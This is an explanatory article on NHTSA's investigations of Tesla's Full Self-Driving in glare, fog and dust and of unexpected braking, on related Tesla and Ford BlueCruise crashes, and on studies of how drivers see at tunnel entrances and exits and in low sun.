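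This failure is particularly hard for the software to detect, because a network that misses a vehicle in the glare gives the same output as it would for an empty road. The car therefore needs a separate check on image quality. The sudden disappearance of the vehicle ahead might also be a clue, but only if the network had already detected that vehicle.

Even a correct warning can come too late. Suppose that heavy glare begins 150 metres before a stationary lorry, and that a car enters it at 100 km/h. If the software takes two seconds to recognise the glare and another second to show an alert, the car is 67 metres from the lorry when the alert appears. Stopping takes 48 metres under hard braking, so the driver has to start braking within 0.7 seconds, much less time than most people need to take over. In a later request for information, NHTSA asked Tesla how long each of these delays actually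 is.

Tesla told NHTSA that its update to the degradation detection might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. "Affected" could mean anything from an earlier alert to no crash at all. The statement implies that the update would probably have made no difference in the other six. Nine reported crashes are not a representative sample of drives in poor visibility, so these figures don't show that the update works a third of the time. NHTSA says that its concerns extend to the updated system, and in March 2026 it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

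### A yellow alert without a chime

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is the most detailed public document on how Tesla handles degraded vision. It contains 24 numbered requests that the agency sent Tesla on 2 July 2026.

In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA also asked why, and requested any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to notice that they had to step in. A driver looking at the road or a phone can hear a chime but may miss a yellow message on a screen, especially when the sun is shining on it.

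The change may have been reasonable, since drivers soon ignore a loud alarm that is usually false. The fatal Arizona crash happened before 2024, so the change can't have contributed to it. NHTSA has not said whether the change contributed to any of the other crashes.

The agency also wants everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". It calls the document particularly relevant to the design of the degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, which works better than cameras in glare and fog, but it doesn't show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

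Several requests deal with Tesla's claim, made on an earnings call in April 2025, that it had developed "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla claims this eliminates the deterioration that glare causes in its cameras. But raw photon counts can't restore detail where the sensor has reached its maximum, or remove dust between the camera and the car ahead.

NHTSA asked which hardware and software versions use photon counting, what tests Tesla had run in reduced visibility, and whether photon counting would have helped in each crash. It also asked whether Tesla had adjusted the thresholds of its degradation detection because of photon counting. If engineers expected the new processing to deal with glare, they might have raised the amount of glare needed to trigger a driver warning. The warning would then come later when the processing failed to handle the glare. Nothing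 public shows that Tesla did this.

For two of the updates, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, NHTSA asked how many pictures of fog, glare and dust Tesla had used for training and testing. It also requested counts of the software's correct alarms, missed problems, false alarms and cases where it correctly gave no alarm, which would give its detection and false-alarm rates. Both rates would depend on the pictures in Tesla's test set. If most of the fog in it is thick, for example, the detection rate could be high even if the software often misses thin fog at dusk.

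The investigation covers only reduced visibility, which NHTSA defines as circumstances that the car cannot clear. In a footnote, the agency notes that wipers and headlights may clear some conditions, for example general rain and darkness, and that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. The investigation therefore largely excludes ordinary night driving. It may also exclude tunnel exits, at least where the exposure control adjusts quickly enough.

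### Tesla's position and the August deadline

Tesla has said FSD requires a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (2026). Tesla's website advertises that FSD "Drives for You", with a footnote that the driver must actively supervise it and that it doesn't make the car autonomous. On this view, a driver who can see glare or fog through the windscreen shouldn't need an alert.

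The argument has some force, since conditions that blind a camera are often obvious to a person. But drivers can't see how well the camera is working, and a driver whose car has handled glare smoothly on many mornings has little reason to expect trouble on the next one. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene.

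Tesla's public statements also weaken its argument. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight with "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". The company also claimed, from its own account, that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. NHTSA listed 15 such statements and asked Tesla whether each was accurate and whether each implied more automation than the car has. NHTSA did not say how many of the drivers in the nine crashes had seen any of them.

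Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to respond to the agency's 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that Tesla asked for more time on eight of them a week before the deadline, and that the agency agreed the next day. The extension, to 23 September, covered photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", details of each crash, internal tests, design changes, measures to reduce false braking and the full list of driver alerts. The request about the yellow colour and the missing chime kept its August deadline, as did those about training pictures for the failsafe software and about the public statements.

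In mid-October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis. Tesla's answers may never become fully public, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential. Tesla did so for an entire set of answers in mid-2025, and the agency's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that no public version of them exists.

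### Braking on sunny roads

The earlier investigation, PE22002, concerned *unexpected braking* (drivers often call it phantom braking), in which a car slows with no obstacle ahead. NHTSA opened the case in February 2022 for about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, after complaints to the agency rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 within seven weeks. It closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything.

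NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) gives a total of about 25,900 reports, nearly all from Tesla's own records. That is one for every 27 cars, although one car can account for several. In a typical complaint, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds. Many complainants mentioned fast roads in sunshine, with shadows on the surface.

This fits what a camera records, since the edge of a shadow can have much stronger contrast than a lane line. But it is weaker evidence than it seems that shadows raised the risk, because long drives on fast roads often take place in fine weather, when roads usually have shadows on them. To find out whether they did, NHTSA would have needed to know how often the cars crossed similar shadows without braking.

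NHTSA identified no collisions. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Simple arithmetic helps to explain why nobody hit them from behind. If the following driver brakes just as hard after a delay, the gap between the cars shrinks by

lost gap = loss of speed × delay

If a car loses 20 mph (8.9 metres per second) and the driver behind responds 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by about 13 metres. A driver who keeps a two-second gap at 110 km/h is 61 metres behind and has enough room, but one who follows at 10 metres would hit the car in front. The hazard therefore depends largely on the traffic behind, which the braking car's driver can't control.

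Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Two updates that Tesla released in early 2022 to address unexpected deceleration may well have helped. NHTSA noticed that complaints also rose and fell with publicity from recalls, news stories and the opening of the investigation. Owners may have got used to the deceleration and stopped reporting it, or sold their cars. The agency pointed out that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

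| | Reduced visibility (EA26002) | Unexpected braking (PE22002) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected error | No warning, or a late one | Braking with no obstacle ahead |
| Conditions | Glare, fog, dust | Often sun and shadows |
| Cars covered | About 3.2 million | About 695,000 |
| Complaints by owners to NHTSA | None listed | 1,182 |
| Crashes counted | 9 | 0 |

NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) shows the contrast in owners' complaints, listing none as a basis for the visibility case. Drivers notice immediately when a car brakes for no reason, but they rarely notice that it has failed to detect something unless they were about to hit it.

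### Missing a hazard or braking for a shadow

Automatic braking software has to decide whether an unclear shape is an obstacle or empty road. Suppose it gives each shape an obstacle score, and scores for the same kind of object are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In clear light, shadows score 0 on average and stationary cars score 6. If the car brakes for anything above 3, it brakes for about one shadow in 740 and misses about one stationary car in 740.

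In glare, the stationary cars look fainter and score only 3 on average, so the software misses half of them at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold to 1 reduces the misses to about 2%, but the car then brakes for 16% of the shadows, which would make the system unusable on a tree-lined road. Changing the threshold can only reduce one error by increasing the other. To reduce both, engineers need to separate the two groups of scores again, for example with a better camera, more training pictures with glare, or a second kind of sensor.

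False braking changes what drivers do. Someone who has learned to press the accelerator whenever the car brakes for no visible reason may do the same when it brakes for an obstacle they haven't seen. That is a reason not to tolerate more false braking in order to miss fewer hazards, even though a missed hazard can kill someone and the 25,900 reports included no collision.

NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data matched the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Radar echoes from overhead signs can cause false braking, so removing radar might be expected to reduce such errors. But radar may also have helped to dismiss dark patches on the road that returned no echo. The new camera software may also have been immature.

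NHTSA's letter of July 2026 connects the two investigations. The agency asked Tesla what trade-offs it had observed, including any change in missed detections, for every FSD update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility. A carmaker could reduce complaints by raising its threshold for braking, which might lead to more crashes, or by improving its detection, which would reduce crashes too. Complaint figures alone can't distinguish between the two.

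### The Bay Bridge tunnel pile-up

On 24 November 2022, a 2021 Tesla Model S slowed sharply on San Francisco's Bay Bridge, and eight vehicles collided. Dnistran (2023) reports in *Here's What Happened In The 8-Car Pileup In SF* that the crash happened in the Yerba Buena Tunnel, which carries the bridge's traffic through an island. Nine people were injured, including a two-year-old child. Surveillance footage that The Intercept published in January 2023 shows the car changing lanes and braking abruptly in the far-left lane.

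The driver told police that FSD had been on and had malfunctioned (Claims Journal, 2022). He said the car changed lanes in the tunnel and slowed from about 55 mph (89 km/h) to 20 mph (32 km/h) for no apparent reason. The officer who wrote the report could not verify that FSD was active. The police concluded that the Tesla had made an unsafe lane change and slowed directly in front of another car, whose driver had no time to react.

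Federal crash data later gave some support to the driver's account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 434* quotes a CNN report that the data showed driver assistance had been on within 30 seconds of the crash. Notebookcheck's *Government investigation finds Tesla FSD was indeed engaged* goes further, describing the data release as the result of a special crash investigation that confirmed the driver's claim.

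Manufacturers must report certain crashes if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. At 55 mph, a car covers about 740 metres in that time, more than four times the length of this tunnel. The data therefore don't show why the car slowed down. FSD may have braked it, or the driver may have switched FSD off before the tunnel.

Neither the police account nor the federal data lists the light in the tunnel as the cause of the braking. Cameras have well-documented trouble at tunnel exits, but a wrong map, a misjudged lane change or the driver pressing the brake could also have caused it.

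The pile-up is consistent with NHTSA's finding of no collisions in PE22002, because that case covered only the Model 3 and Model Y. It also shows how much the traffic behind matters. With a loss of 35 mph and the same 1.5-second delay, the gap shrinks by 23 metres instead of 13, and a car that has just changed lanes may not leave that much room.

### A wedge of road in Mountain View

In March 2018, a Tesla Model X hit a barrier on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's less extensive Level 2 system. The NTSB published its report on the crash in 2020.

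The barrier stood where a ramp exited the main road on the left. The gore, the wedge of asphalt between the two roadways, lay in front of the barrier and had a painted line on either side. It starts as a point and widens to about the width of a lane, so software that looks for two lines with bare asphalt between them may mistake it for a lane.

The car's recorded data showed that Autopilot steered left into the gore several seconds before the crash. The car was then no longer following the vehicle ahead, so its cruise control accelerated towards the set speed of 75 mph. The car hit the barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h). The driver neither braked nor steered away.

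The NTSB attributed the steering error to the limits of the car's vision software. The paint near the gore was worn, and the investigators thought the software had probably lost the correct line or followed a clearer one on the far side of the gore. This explanation is plausible, though less certain than the speed and steering data. It does not depend on glare or darkness, and the crash happened on a dry morning in daylight.

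Other details come from interested parties. The driver's family said he had complained that the car steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips. Soon after the crash, Tesla stated that the driver had an unobstructed view of the barrier for about five seconds and 150 metres. Both statements can be true. A driver who knew about the fault had reason to watch that stretch closely, but the car had also driven him past the barrier safely many times.

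Phone records showed that a game had been running during the trip, and NTSB inferred that it had probably distracted the driver. NTSB listed the steering error, the driver's distraction and his overreliance on Autopilot as the probable cause, and Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver attention as a contributing factor. An earlier crash had left the cushion in front of the barrier useless, which made the driver's injuries worse. The worn lane markings were only one of several factors, and a repaired cushion or a more attentive driver might have saved his life despite them.

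### Two night crashes with BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways while a camera checks that they are watching the road. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in San Antonio, Texas, hit a car stopped in a middle lane of an interstate at night, killing the other driver. The following month, another Mach-E hit stationary vehicles on an interstate in Philadelphia at about three in the morning, killing two people.

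Investigators found that BlueCruise was active before both crashes and that both cars were travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h). In San Antonio, a witness said the stationary car had no lights on, which would have made it very hard for anyone to see. In Philadelphia, prosecutors charged the Mach-E's driver with homicide while driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Although the charge doesn't prove the driver was impaired, it is a reason not to use that crash to judge how well a sober driver supervises automation.

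NHTSA upgraded its BlueCruise investigation to an engineering analysis in January 2025. The agency reported that the system's limited ability to detect stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be a factor in both crashes. It also reported that Ford had deliberately designed its adaptive cruise control not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more.

Carmakers have long prevented false braking by having cars ignore stationary objects. At high speed the car has to decide whether to brake while an object is still far away, and most stationary radar echoes come from signs, bridges and barriers, so ignoring them all avoids many errors. But the cruise control would then drive into a stopped car without slowing, unless the driver or a separate emergency braking system intervened.

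Even late braking would have helped. Suppose a car at 113 km/h detects a stopped vehicle at the edge of its dipped beams, 60 metres ahead, responds after half a second and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It can't stop in time, but it slows to about 59 km/h before impact, leaving less than a third of its original kinetic energy. Reflectors on the stopped car might let the system detect it sooner.

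BlueCruise and FSD failed in different ways. In the additional crashes that Tesla disclosed in its answers, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Ford's cruise control would not have responded to a stationary vehicle at that speed even if its sensors had detected it. Better cameras or more training images from dark roads might help with Tesla's detection failures, but they would not fix Ford's problem unless Ford also changed its rule for stationary vehicles.

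### Why nine crashes don't give a crash rate

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes of cars with Level 2 systems (NHTSA, *Summary Report*, 2022). A manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about, and how it learns of them varies with the equipment in the car. Tesla receives crash data from its cars over the mobile network, while other carmakers may depend on a customer's complaint or a lawyer's letter. A company with better data can therefore appear to have more crashes.

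Tesla's data have large gaps too. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which concerns Autopilot, Tesla mostly received data from crashes in which an airbag or a similar device had gone off. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes, so a Tesla that scraped a barrier in fog might not appear in the reports. In the visibility investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all FSD crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

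Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three more fatal crashes from federal filings and question how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted records. The fact that Autopilot or FSD was on does not establish that the system or poor visibility caused a crash.

Drivers' statements cannot replace the missing data, because drivers may have a reason to blame the car or may be mistaken about which system was on. After a Tesla struck a parked patrol car at a night-time road closure in California on 13 October 2026, its driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends noted that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active.

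NHTSA's Autopilot review began with 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. The agency excluded about half, for example because the data were insufficient or Autopilot had been off. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. Poor visibility is not the obvious explanation for these crashes.

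People outside the companies also don't know how far the cars drove in each condition. If FSD had covered 10 million kilometres in heavy glare, fog and dust, nine crashes would mean one every 1.1 million kilometres, but if it had covered a billion, the rate would be a hundred times lower. To judge the system, NHTSA would also need the crash rate of people driving themselves in the same conditions, because low sun and fog cause crashes without automation too.

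The July 2026 letter requests Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not a breakdown by light or weather. Even a full answer would therefore not provide a crash rate in glare.

The nine cases also include only failures that ended in a crash, because a driver who brakes in time after FSD has lost the car ahead usually produces no report. If drivers catch 99 out of 100 such failures, there would have been about 900 in total, compared with 18 if they catch half. Tesla could narrow this range without waiting for more crashes. The sun's position can be calculated from the time and place, so Tesla could use its cars' driving logs to work out how often they headed into a low sun with FSD on and how often the driver had to take over.

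## Studies of drivers' sight at tunnels and in low sun

A driver who supervises a Level 2 car is supposed to notice what its software misses, but light that impairs the camera's view often impairs the driver's too. In the tunnel experiments, cameras lost the image mostly at the exit. People should have more trouble seeing at the entrance, because their eyes adapt more slowly to the dark than to bright light. Measurements of real drivers only partly support this.

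### Why eyes adapt more slowly to the dark

The pupil can widen from about 2 to 8 millimetres across, which lets in 16 times as much light. Nerve cells in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, also adjust their sensitivity, mostly within a second or so. Chemical adjustment is slower, because light breaks down the pigment that detects it and the eye has to rebuild that pigment. This takes up to about ten minutes in the cones, the cells for daylight and colour, and half an hour or more in the rods, the cells for near-darkness.

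Drivers' eyes adapt more slowly to a dark tunnel than to the sunlight outside it, because in the tunnel they have to become more sensitive with pigment that the sun has depleted. On the way out, they have plenty of pigment and only need to become less sensitive, which takes seconds. A well-lit tunnel entrance is bright enough for the cones to work, so the worst of the difficulty in seeing usually lasts seconds rather than minutes, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres each second.

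Zhao, Dong and colleagues imitated this change in a laboratory for *The Impact of LED Color Rendering on the Dark Adaptation* (2020). Twenty-five people with driving licences looked at a white board in bright light (5,000 cd/m²) for five minutes. The researchers then switched off the bright lamps, leaving 40 cd/m², and the participants timed how long they took to find a letter C three metres away and see which way it faced. The letter was 20 millimetres across, so it looked as big as a 47-centimetre object at 70 metres.

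Participants reacted fastest to yellow, silver and white letters and slowest to red and brown ones. Lamps that reproduced colours more faithfully usually shortened reaction times. Because these times include searching for the letter, and participants knew the light was about to change, the experiment is better for comparing lamps and colours than for estimating how long a surprised driver would see poorly.

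### The black hole and the white hole

A tunnel can look like a black hole to a driver who is still outside, because their eyes are adapted to the sunlit road, rock and sky and the interior is too dim for them to see. Light from the surroundings also scatters in the air, the windscreen and the eye, adding a bright haze over the tunnel mouth.

Mehri, Farhang Dehghan and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of contrast perception of obstacles in a tunnel entrance*, calculated the effect for a tunnel in Ilam, Iran. They placed a grey obstacle at the entrance and measured 41 cd/m² for the obstacle and 17 for the road, a Weber contrast of 141%. They then estimated the veil for a driver 70 metres away, the distance needed to stop from 65 km/h on a wet road. The air contributed 308 cd/m², the windscreen 238 and scatter inside the eye 128, or 674 in total. They assumed that 80% of the light from the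 obstacle and the road reached the driver, so the remaining contrast was

0.8 · (41 − 17) / (0.8 · 17 + 674) ≈ 2.8%

The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) recommends a perceived contrast of at least 28%. To reach that with the same veil, the entrance lighting would have to be about 12 times as bright, giving a road luminance of roughly 210 cd/m². Planting trees or painting pale concrete dark around the entrance also helps by reducing the veil. The result is for one tunnel at noon on a summer day, and nobody tested whether drivers could see the obstacle.

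At the exit the contrast reverses. The driver's eyes have adjusted to the tunnel, so the sunlit road beyond it looks like a uniform white patch. A lorry in front of the patch may stand out as a silhouette, but the driver may miss a stopped car or a bend beyond the exit. Scattered light from the patch also hides details on the dark road just before the exit.

Daylight fades very quickly inside a tunnel. In *Lighting Environment Optimization of Highway Tunnel Entrance Based on Simulation Research*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2019) simulated a tunnel in Zhejiang, China. At 12:30 on a summer day, the simulated light falling on the road dropped from 97,671 lux five metres outside the entrance to 282 lux five metres inside. A car at 100 km/h covers those ten metres in 0.36 seconds. In mixed weather, the team's light meters recorded a smaller drop over the same distance, by a factor of about 5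 to 9, compared with at least 36 in the simulation. The researchers attribute the difference to reflections from the tunnel walls and to the air inside.

### How bright the entrance should be

Tunnel designers choose the entrance lighting by comparing it with the light outside:

*k* = *L*th / *L*20

Su, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Traffic Safety Improvement via Optimizing Light Environment in Highway Tunnels*, define *L*20 as the average luminance in a 20° field of view around the entrance, measured from a safe stopping distance. *L*th is the average luminance of the road in the threshold zone, just inside the tunnel. If *L*20 is 4,000 cd/m² and the designers choose 0.05 for *k*, the ratio of *L*th to *L*20, the road in the threshold zone needs an average luminance of 0.05 × 4,000 = 200 cd/m².

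Countries use different values of *k*, depending partly on speed and traffic. Zhao and colleagues give a range of 40 to 140 cd/m² for entrances under the Chinese guidelines. Beyond the threshold zone, the lighting can dim in steps as the driver's eyes adapt. Under the CIE's test, the lighting is good enough if a driver at the stopping distance can see a grey cube with sides of 20 centimetres.

Under the same rule, tunnel entrances need much more light at noon than at night. If the clouds clear and *L*20 rises from 4,000 to 6,000 cd/m², lamps fixed at 200 cd/m² give a *k* of only 0.033. Su and colleagues describe a control system that measures the light outside and adjusts the lamps in steps of no more than 2 cd/m². But *L*20 is an average, so one tunnel may be harder to see into than another with the same *L*20. Bright snow close to the tunnel mouth, for example, scatters more light over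 it than equally bright snow at the edge of the field.

### Where drivers look and how much they slow down

In *How eye movement and driving performance vary before, during, and after entering*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016) recorded 18 drivers on a motorway in Shaanxi, China. Nine were novices, who had held a licence for less than three years, and nine were experienced. Each drove through several tunnels in the afternoon and drove back at night. The researchers analysed the stretch from 250 metres before each entrance to 250 metres inside.

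By day, the experienced drivers held each gaze for an average of 476 milliseconds at 250 metres before the entrance, but only 132 milliseconds 50 metres inside. (The paper's abstract instead describes the duration as increasing.) Novices began to look at more points when they were about 50 metres from the entrance by day and 170 metres from it at night. Around the entrance at night, the share of time spent looking away from the road fell from 19% to 12% for experienced drivers and from 17% to 9% for novices.

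During the day, novice drivers slowed from an average of 69 km/h on the approach to 59 km/h around the tunnel entrance, then sped up to 64 km/h inside. Experienced drivers averaged 66 km/h around the entrance and 70 km/h inside. Slowing down is sensible when drivers can't see well, but like unexpected braking, it shortens the gap to the car behind.

The night results suggest that light is only part of the explanation. After dark, a lit tunnel is usually brighter than the road outside, so there is no black hole, yet the drivers still slowed and concentrated on the road. The walls, the narrower space and the signs may also make drivers do this. But the comparison between day and night is weak because every night drive was also the second drive of the day and went in the opposite direction.

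### Whether the entrance or the exit is harder

In *Safety evaluation of visual load at entrance and exit*, Shang, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested 12 drivers in daylight in a 3,254-metre tunnel near Chongqing, China. The table shows the average change in the drivers' pupil area at different points.

| Position | Change in pupil area |
|---|---|
| 200 to 100 m before the entrance | 10–20% |
| 30 m inside the entrance (peak) | 40% |
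| 100 m inside | below 20% |
| At the exit | 37% |
| Just outside the exit (peak) | 43% |
| More than 100 m outside | mostly below 20% |

The researchers concluded from this, and from how fast the pupils changed, that the entrance and the exit were about equally stressful. They suggest that strain builds up in a long tunnel and makes its exit harder than that of a shorter one.

Pupil size is a poor measure of danger, though. A pupil with 40% more area lets in 1.4 times as much light, but the recorded luminance fell by a factor of 26, from 216 cd/m² near the entrance to 8.4 inside. The retina therefore has to do most of the adapting, and an eye tracker can't measure that. A pupil that shrinks quickly at the exit may also show that the eye is adapting well. The two pupil measures give different locations for the hardest part of the entrance. Pupil area changed most 30 metres inside, but the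 speed of the change indicated no discomfort until 100 metres.

For *Physiological indices and driving performance of drivers at tunnel entrances and exits* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues recorded the heart rate, pupils and lane position of 25 drivers in a simulator as they went through 12 virtual tunnels, from 1 to 20 kilometres long. Heart rate and steering were unsettled from 250 to 75 metres before the entrance and again for the first 200 metres inside. At the exit, the disturbance extended only from 50 metres before it to 200 metres beyond, but the changes were larger. The team still concluded that the entrance affected drivers more.

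In a driving simulator, drivers' heart rate rose from 9% to 17% above its resting level between 250 and 175 metres before the tunnel entrance. The simulator changed the brightness of its picture only within 100 metres of the tunnel, so dark adaptation can't explain this rise. The drivers probably reacted to the sight of the tunnel.

A simulator is also a poor test of how drivers see when leaving a tunnel, because its screens are far dimmer than a sunlit road, let alone the sun, and hardly dazzle anyone. Xu and colleagues' simulation had no other traffic. Their drivers strayed up to about 45 centimetres from the middle of the lane after leaving the tunnel. This caused them no difficulty, but it might have beside a lorry.

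In a survey by Su and colleagues in one Chinese province, 78% of drivers chose the exit and threshold zones as the most dangerous parts of a tunnel. The published result combines the two zones, so it doesn't show whether drivers thought the entrance or the exit was worse. Eyes adapt more slowly to darkness than to light, which suggests that an obstacle just inside the entrance stays hard to see for longer than one just past the exit. But the exit may be equally demanding, because the driver meets glare, wind, weather and a change of speed all at once.

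### Crash rates by tunnel zone

Crash statistics measure harm directly. In *Trafikkulykker i Vegtunneler 2* (Traffic Accidents in Road Tunnels 2), Amundsen and Engebretsen (2008) analysed 926 injury crashes that Norwegian police recorded from 2001 to 2006. The study covered 797 tunnels on national roads and the last 50 metres of road before them. Its crash rates are per million vehicle-kilometres.

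| Zone | Injury crashes | Rate, all tunnels | Rate, tunnels of at least 500 m | Deaths per 100 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 50 m before the tunnel | 187 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 3.2 |
| First 50 m inside | 172 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 3.5 |
| Next 100 m | 187 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 4.8 |
| Rest of the tunnel | 380 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 6.6 |

Across all tunnels, drivers were about three times as likely to have an injury crash per kilometre close to the entrance as deep inside. For a tunnel one kilometre long, the rates in the fourth column give about 0.12 injury crashes per million passages, or one in roughly 8.5 million. The 200 metres around the entrance account for about 42% of that risk but 19% of the distance.

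These zones can't show whether entrances are worse than exits, because most of the crashes happened in single-tube tunnels with two-way traffic, where every tunnel mouth is both an entrance and an exit.

Many papers state that 63.7% of tunnel crashes happen at entrances. Wang and colleagues attribute the figure to the "Norway Highway Bureau" without naming a publication, and Mehri and colleagues repeat it. Shang and colleagues instead cite a 2014 Chinese paper on tunnel lighting, and call the figure an accident rate, although it is a share of crashes. In the Norwegian counts for all tunnels, no combination of zones gives 63.7%. The last 50 metres outside and the first 150 metres inside account for 59% of the crashes in all tunnels, but only 43% in tunnels of at least 500 metres. The share depends heavily on tunnel length, because the entrance zones make up nearly all of a short tunnel. The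 crash rates are therefore more useful than any single percentage, and no known source justifies using the 63.7% figure.

### How much of the entrance risk comes from light

Some details of the Norwegian data are consistent with light contributing to crashes. Crashes were more frequent than traffic volume would explain in the summer months and in two hours around midday, when the contrast between outside and inside is greatest. The first 50 metres were safer in tunnels shorter than 500 metres than in longer ones. Amundsen and Engebretsen suggest this is because drivers can see through short tunnels, so the light changes less.

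Other details suggest that traffic is a factor. Crashes were also more frequent than expected between midnight and 5 a.m., when tunnel entrances don't look like black holes. Twin-tube tunnels in towns had a rate of 0.28 in the first 50 metres inside, compared with 0.14 in the countryside, though the rural figure is based on only 13 crashes. Sunlight is similar in both places, but the urban tunnels have queues at rush hour. Crashes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, mostly rear-end collisions and crashes while changing lanes, made up 43% of the total, compared with 24% on all national roads.

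Drivers who slow down because of the change in light can also be hit from behind. In the Chongqing tests, drivers slowed from 103 to 75 km/h over the last 200 metres before the entrance. If the driver behind responds 1.5 seconds late, the gap shrinks by about 12 metres. A crash report would probably record a rear-end collision, even if the driver in front slowed because of the black hole.

Older data can't separate the causes either. A study of Norwegian tunnels in the 1970s, almost 80% of them unlit, found a crash rate of 0.86 within 50 metres either side of the entrance and 0.17 in the middle. By 2001–2006 the entrance rate had fallen by about 70% and the interior rate by half. Better lighting may well have contributed, but over that period Norway also built wider tunnels and cars became safer. A stronger test would change the entrance lighting in some tunnels and compare their crash rates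 with those of similar tunnels left unchanged.

### Tunnels compared with open roads

Tunnels are not especially dangerous to drive through. The study from the 1970s found 0.52 injury crashes per million vehicle-kilometres in tunnels and the 100 metres outside them, compared with 0.5 on open road. According to Amundsen and Engebretsen, studies generally find tunnels about as safe as motorways. Curves, junctions and pedestrians cause many crashes elsewhere, and tunnels have few junctions and hardly any pedestrians.

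Crashes in tunnels tend to be somewhat worse. In the Norwegian data, there were 5.4 deaths for every 100 injury crashes inside tunnels, compared with about 3 for injury crashes in general. The difference is much smaller when serious injuries are counted too, with 17 people killed or seriously injured per 100 crashes in tunnels and 16 in general. Deaths per crash also increased with distance into the tunnel, which the researchers think may be because drivers speed up. But the data include only 46 deaths, so one bad crash could change the pattern.

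Su and colleagues report a similar pattern in China, where tunnels accounted for 0.23% of road crashes in 2019, 0.32% of casualties and 0.95% of direct property losses. These shares suggest that a tunnel crash injures or kills about 1.4 times as many people as the average crash. They don't measure how risky it is to drive through a tunnel, because they don't account for how much of China's traffic uses tunnels.

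Drivers are therefore most likely to crash at the tunnel entrance, though crashes may be most serious in the interior.

### Monotony in very long tunnels

The Lærdal Tunnel in Norway is 24.5 kilometres long, so driving through it at 80 km/h takes about 18 minutes, and the walls hardly change. Its designers added three large caverns with blue light, and yellow light along the edges to suggest a sunrise. The caverns divide the drive into four sections and give drivers something new to look at.

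Ordinary tunnel lamps can make a long drive more tiring. A driver passing a row of lamps sees them flicker at a frequency equal to the car's speed divided by the distance between lamps. Su and colleagues give 2.5 to 15 flashes a second as the uncomfortable range. At 100 km/h, lamps spaced about 1.9 to 11 metres apart flicker within this range, unless they form a nearly continuous line. Switching off some lamps to save energy can bring the flicker into that range, or leave alternating bright and dark bands on the road.

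Su and colleagues also describe a 9.2-kilometre tunnel north of Beijing whose entrance lamps change colour around midday, partly to keep drivers alert. They report smooth traffic and satisfied drivers, but they give no comparison with a similar tunnel that lacks the system.

In the simulator, Xu and colleagues found that drivers' heart rates were more disturbed at the exits of longer tunnels. The labels on the paper's two equations for this trend seem to be swapped. If so, heart rate relative to rest was about 4 percentage points higher after 20 kilometres of tunnel than after one. The researchers interpreted this as accumulated stress. Boredom normally lowers heart rate, so the result is weak evidence of whether the drivers were still paying attention.

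Norwegian injury rates were lowest in the longest tunnels, at 0.08 for those over three kilometres including the approach, compared with 0.24 for those under 100 metres. The risky entrance makes up a smaller part of a long tunnel, so the lower rate doesn't mean monotony is harmless. Single-vehicle crashes, which tired drivers might be expected to have, made up 44% of crashes in undersea tunnels and 35% overall. But undersea tunnels are also steep, and people can drift off the road for many other reasons. Drivers have even less to do when the car steers itself, so results from manual driving may understate the loss of vigilance under automation.

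### Low sun

Glare from a low sun works like the veil over a tunnel mouth, except that most of it comes from a single point. A standard approximation, the Stiles–Holladay formula, gives the veil that scatter inside the eye creates:

*L*veil = 10 · *E* / *θ*²

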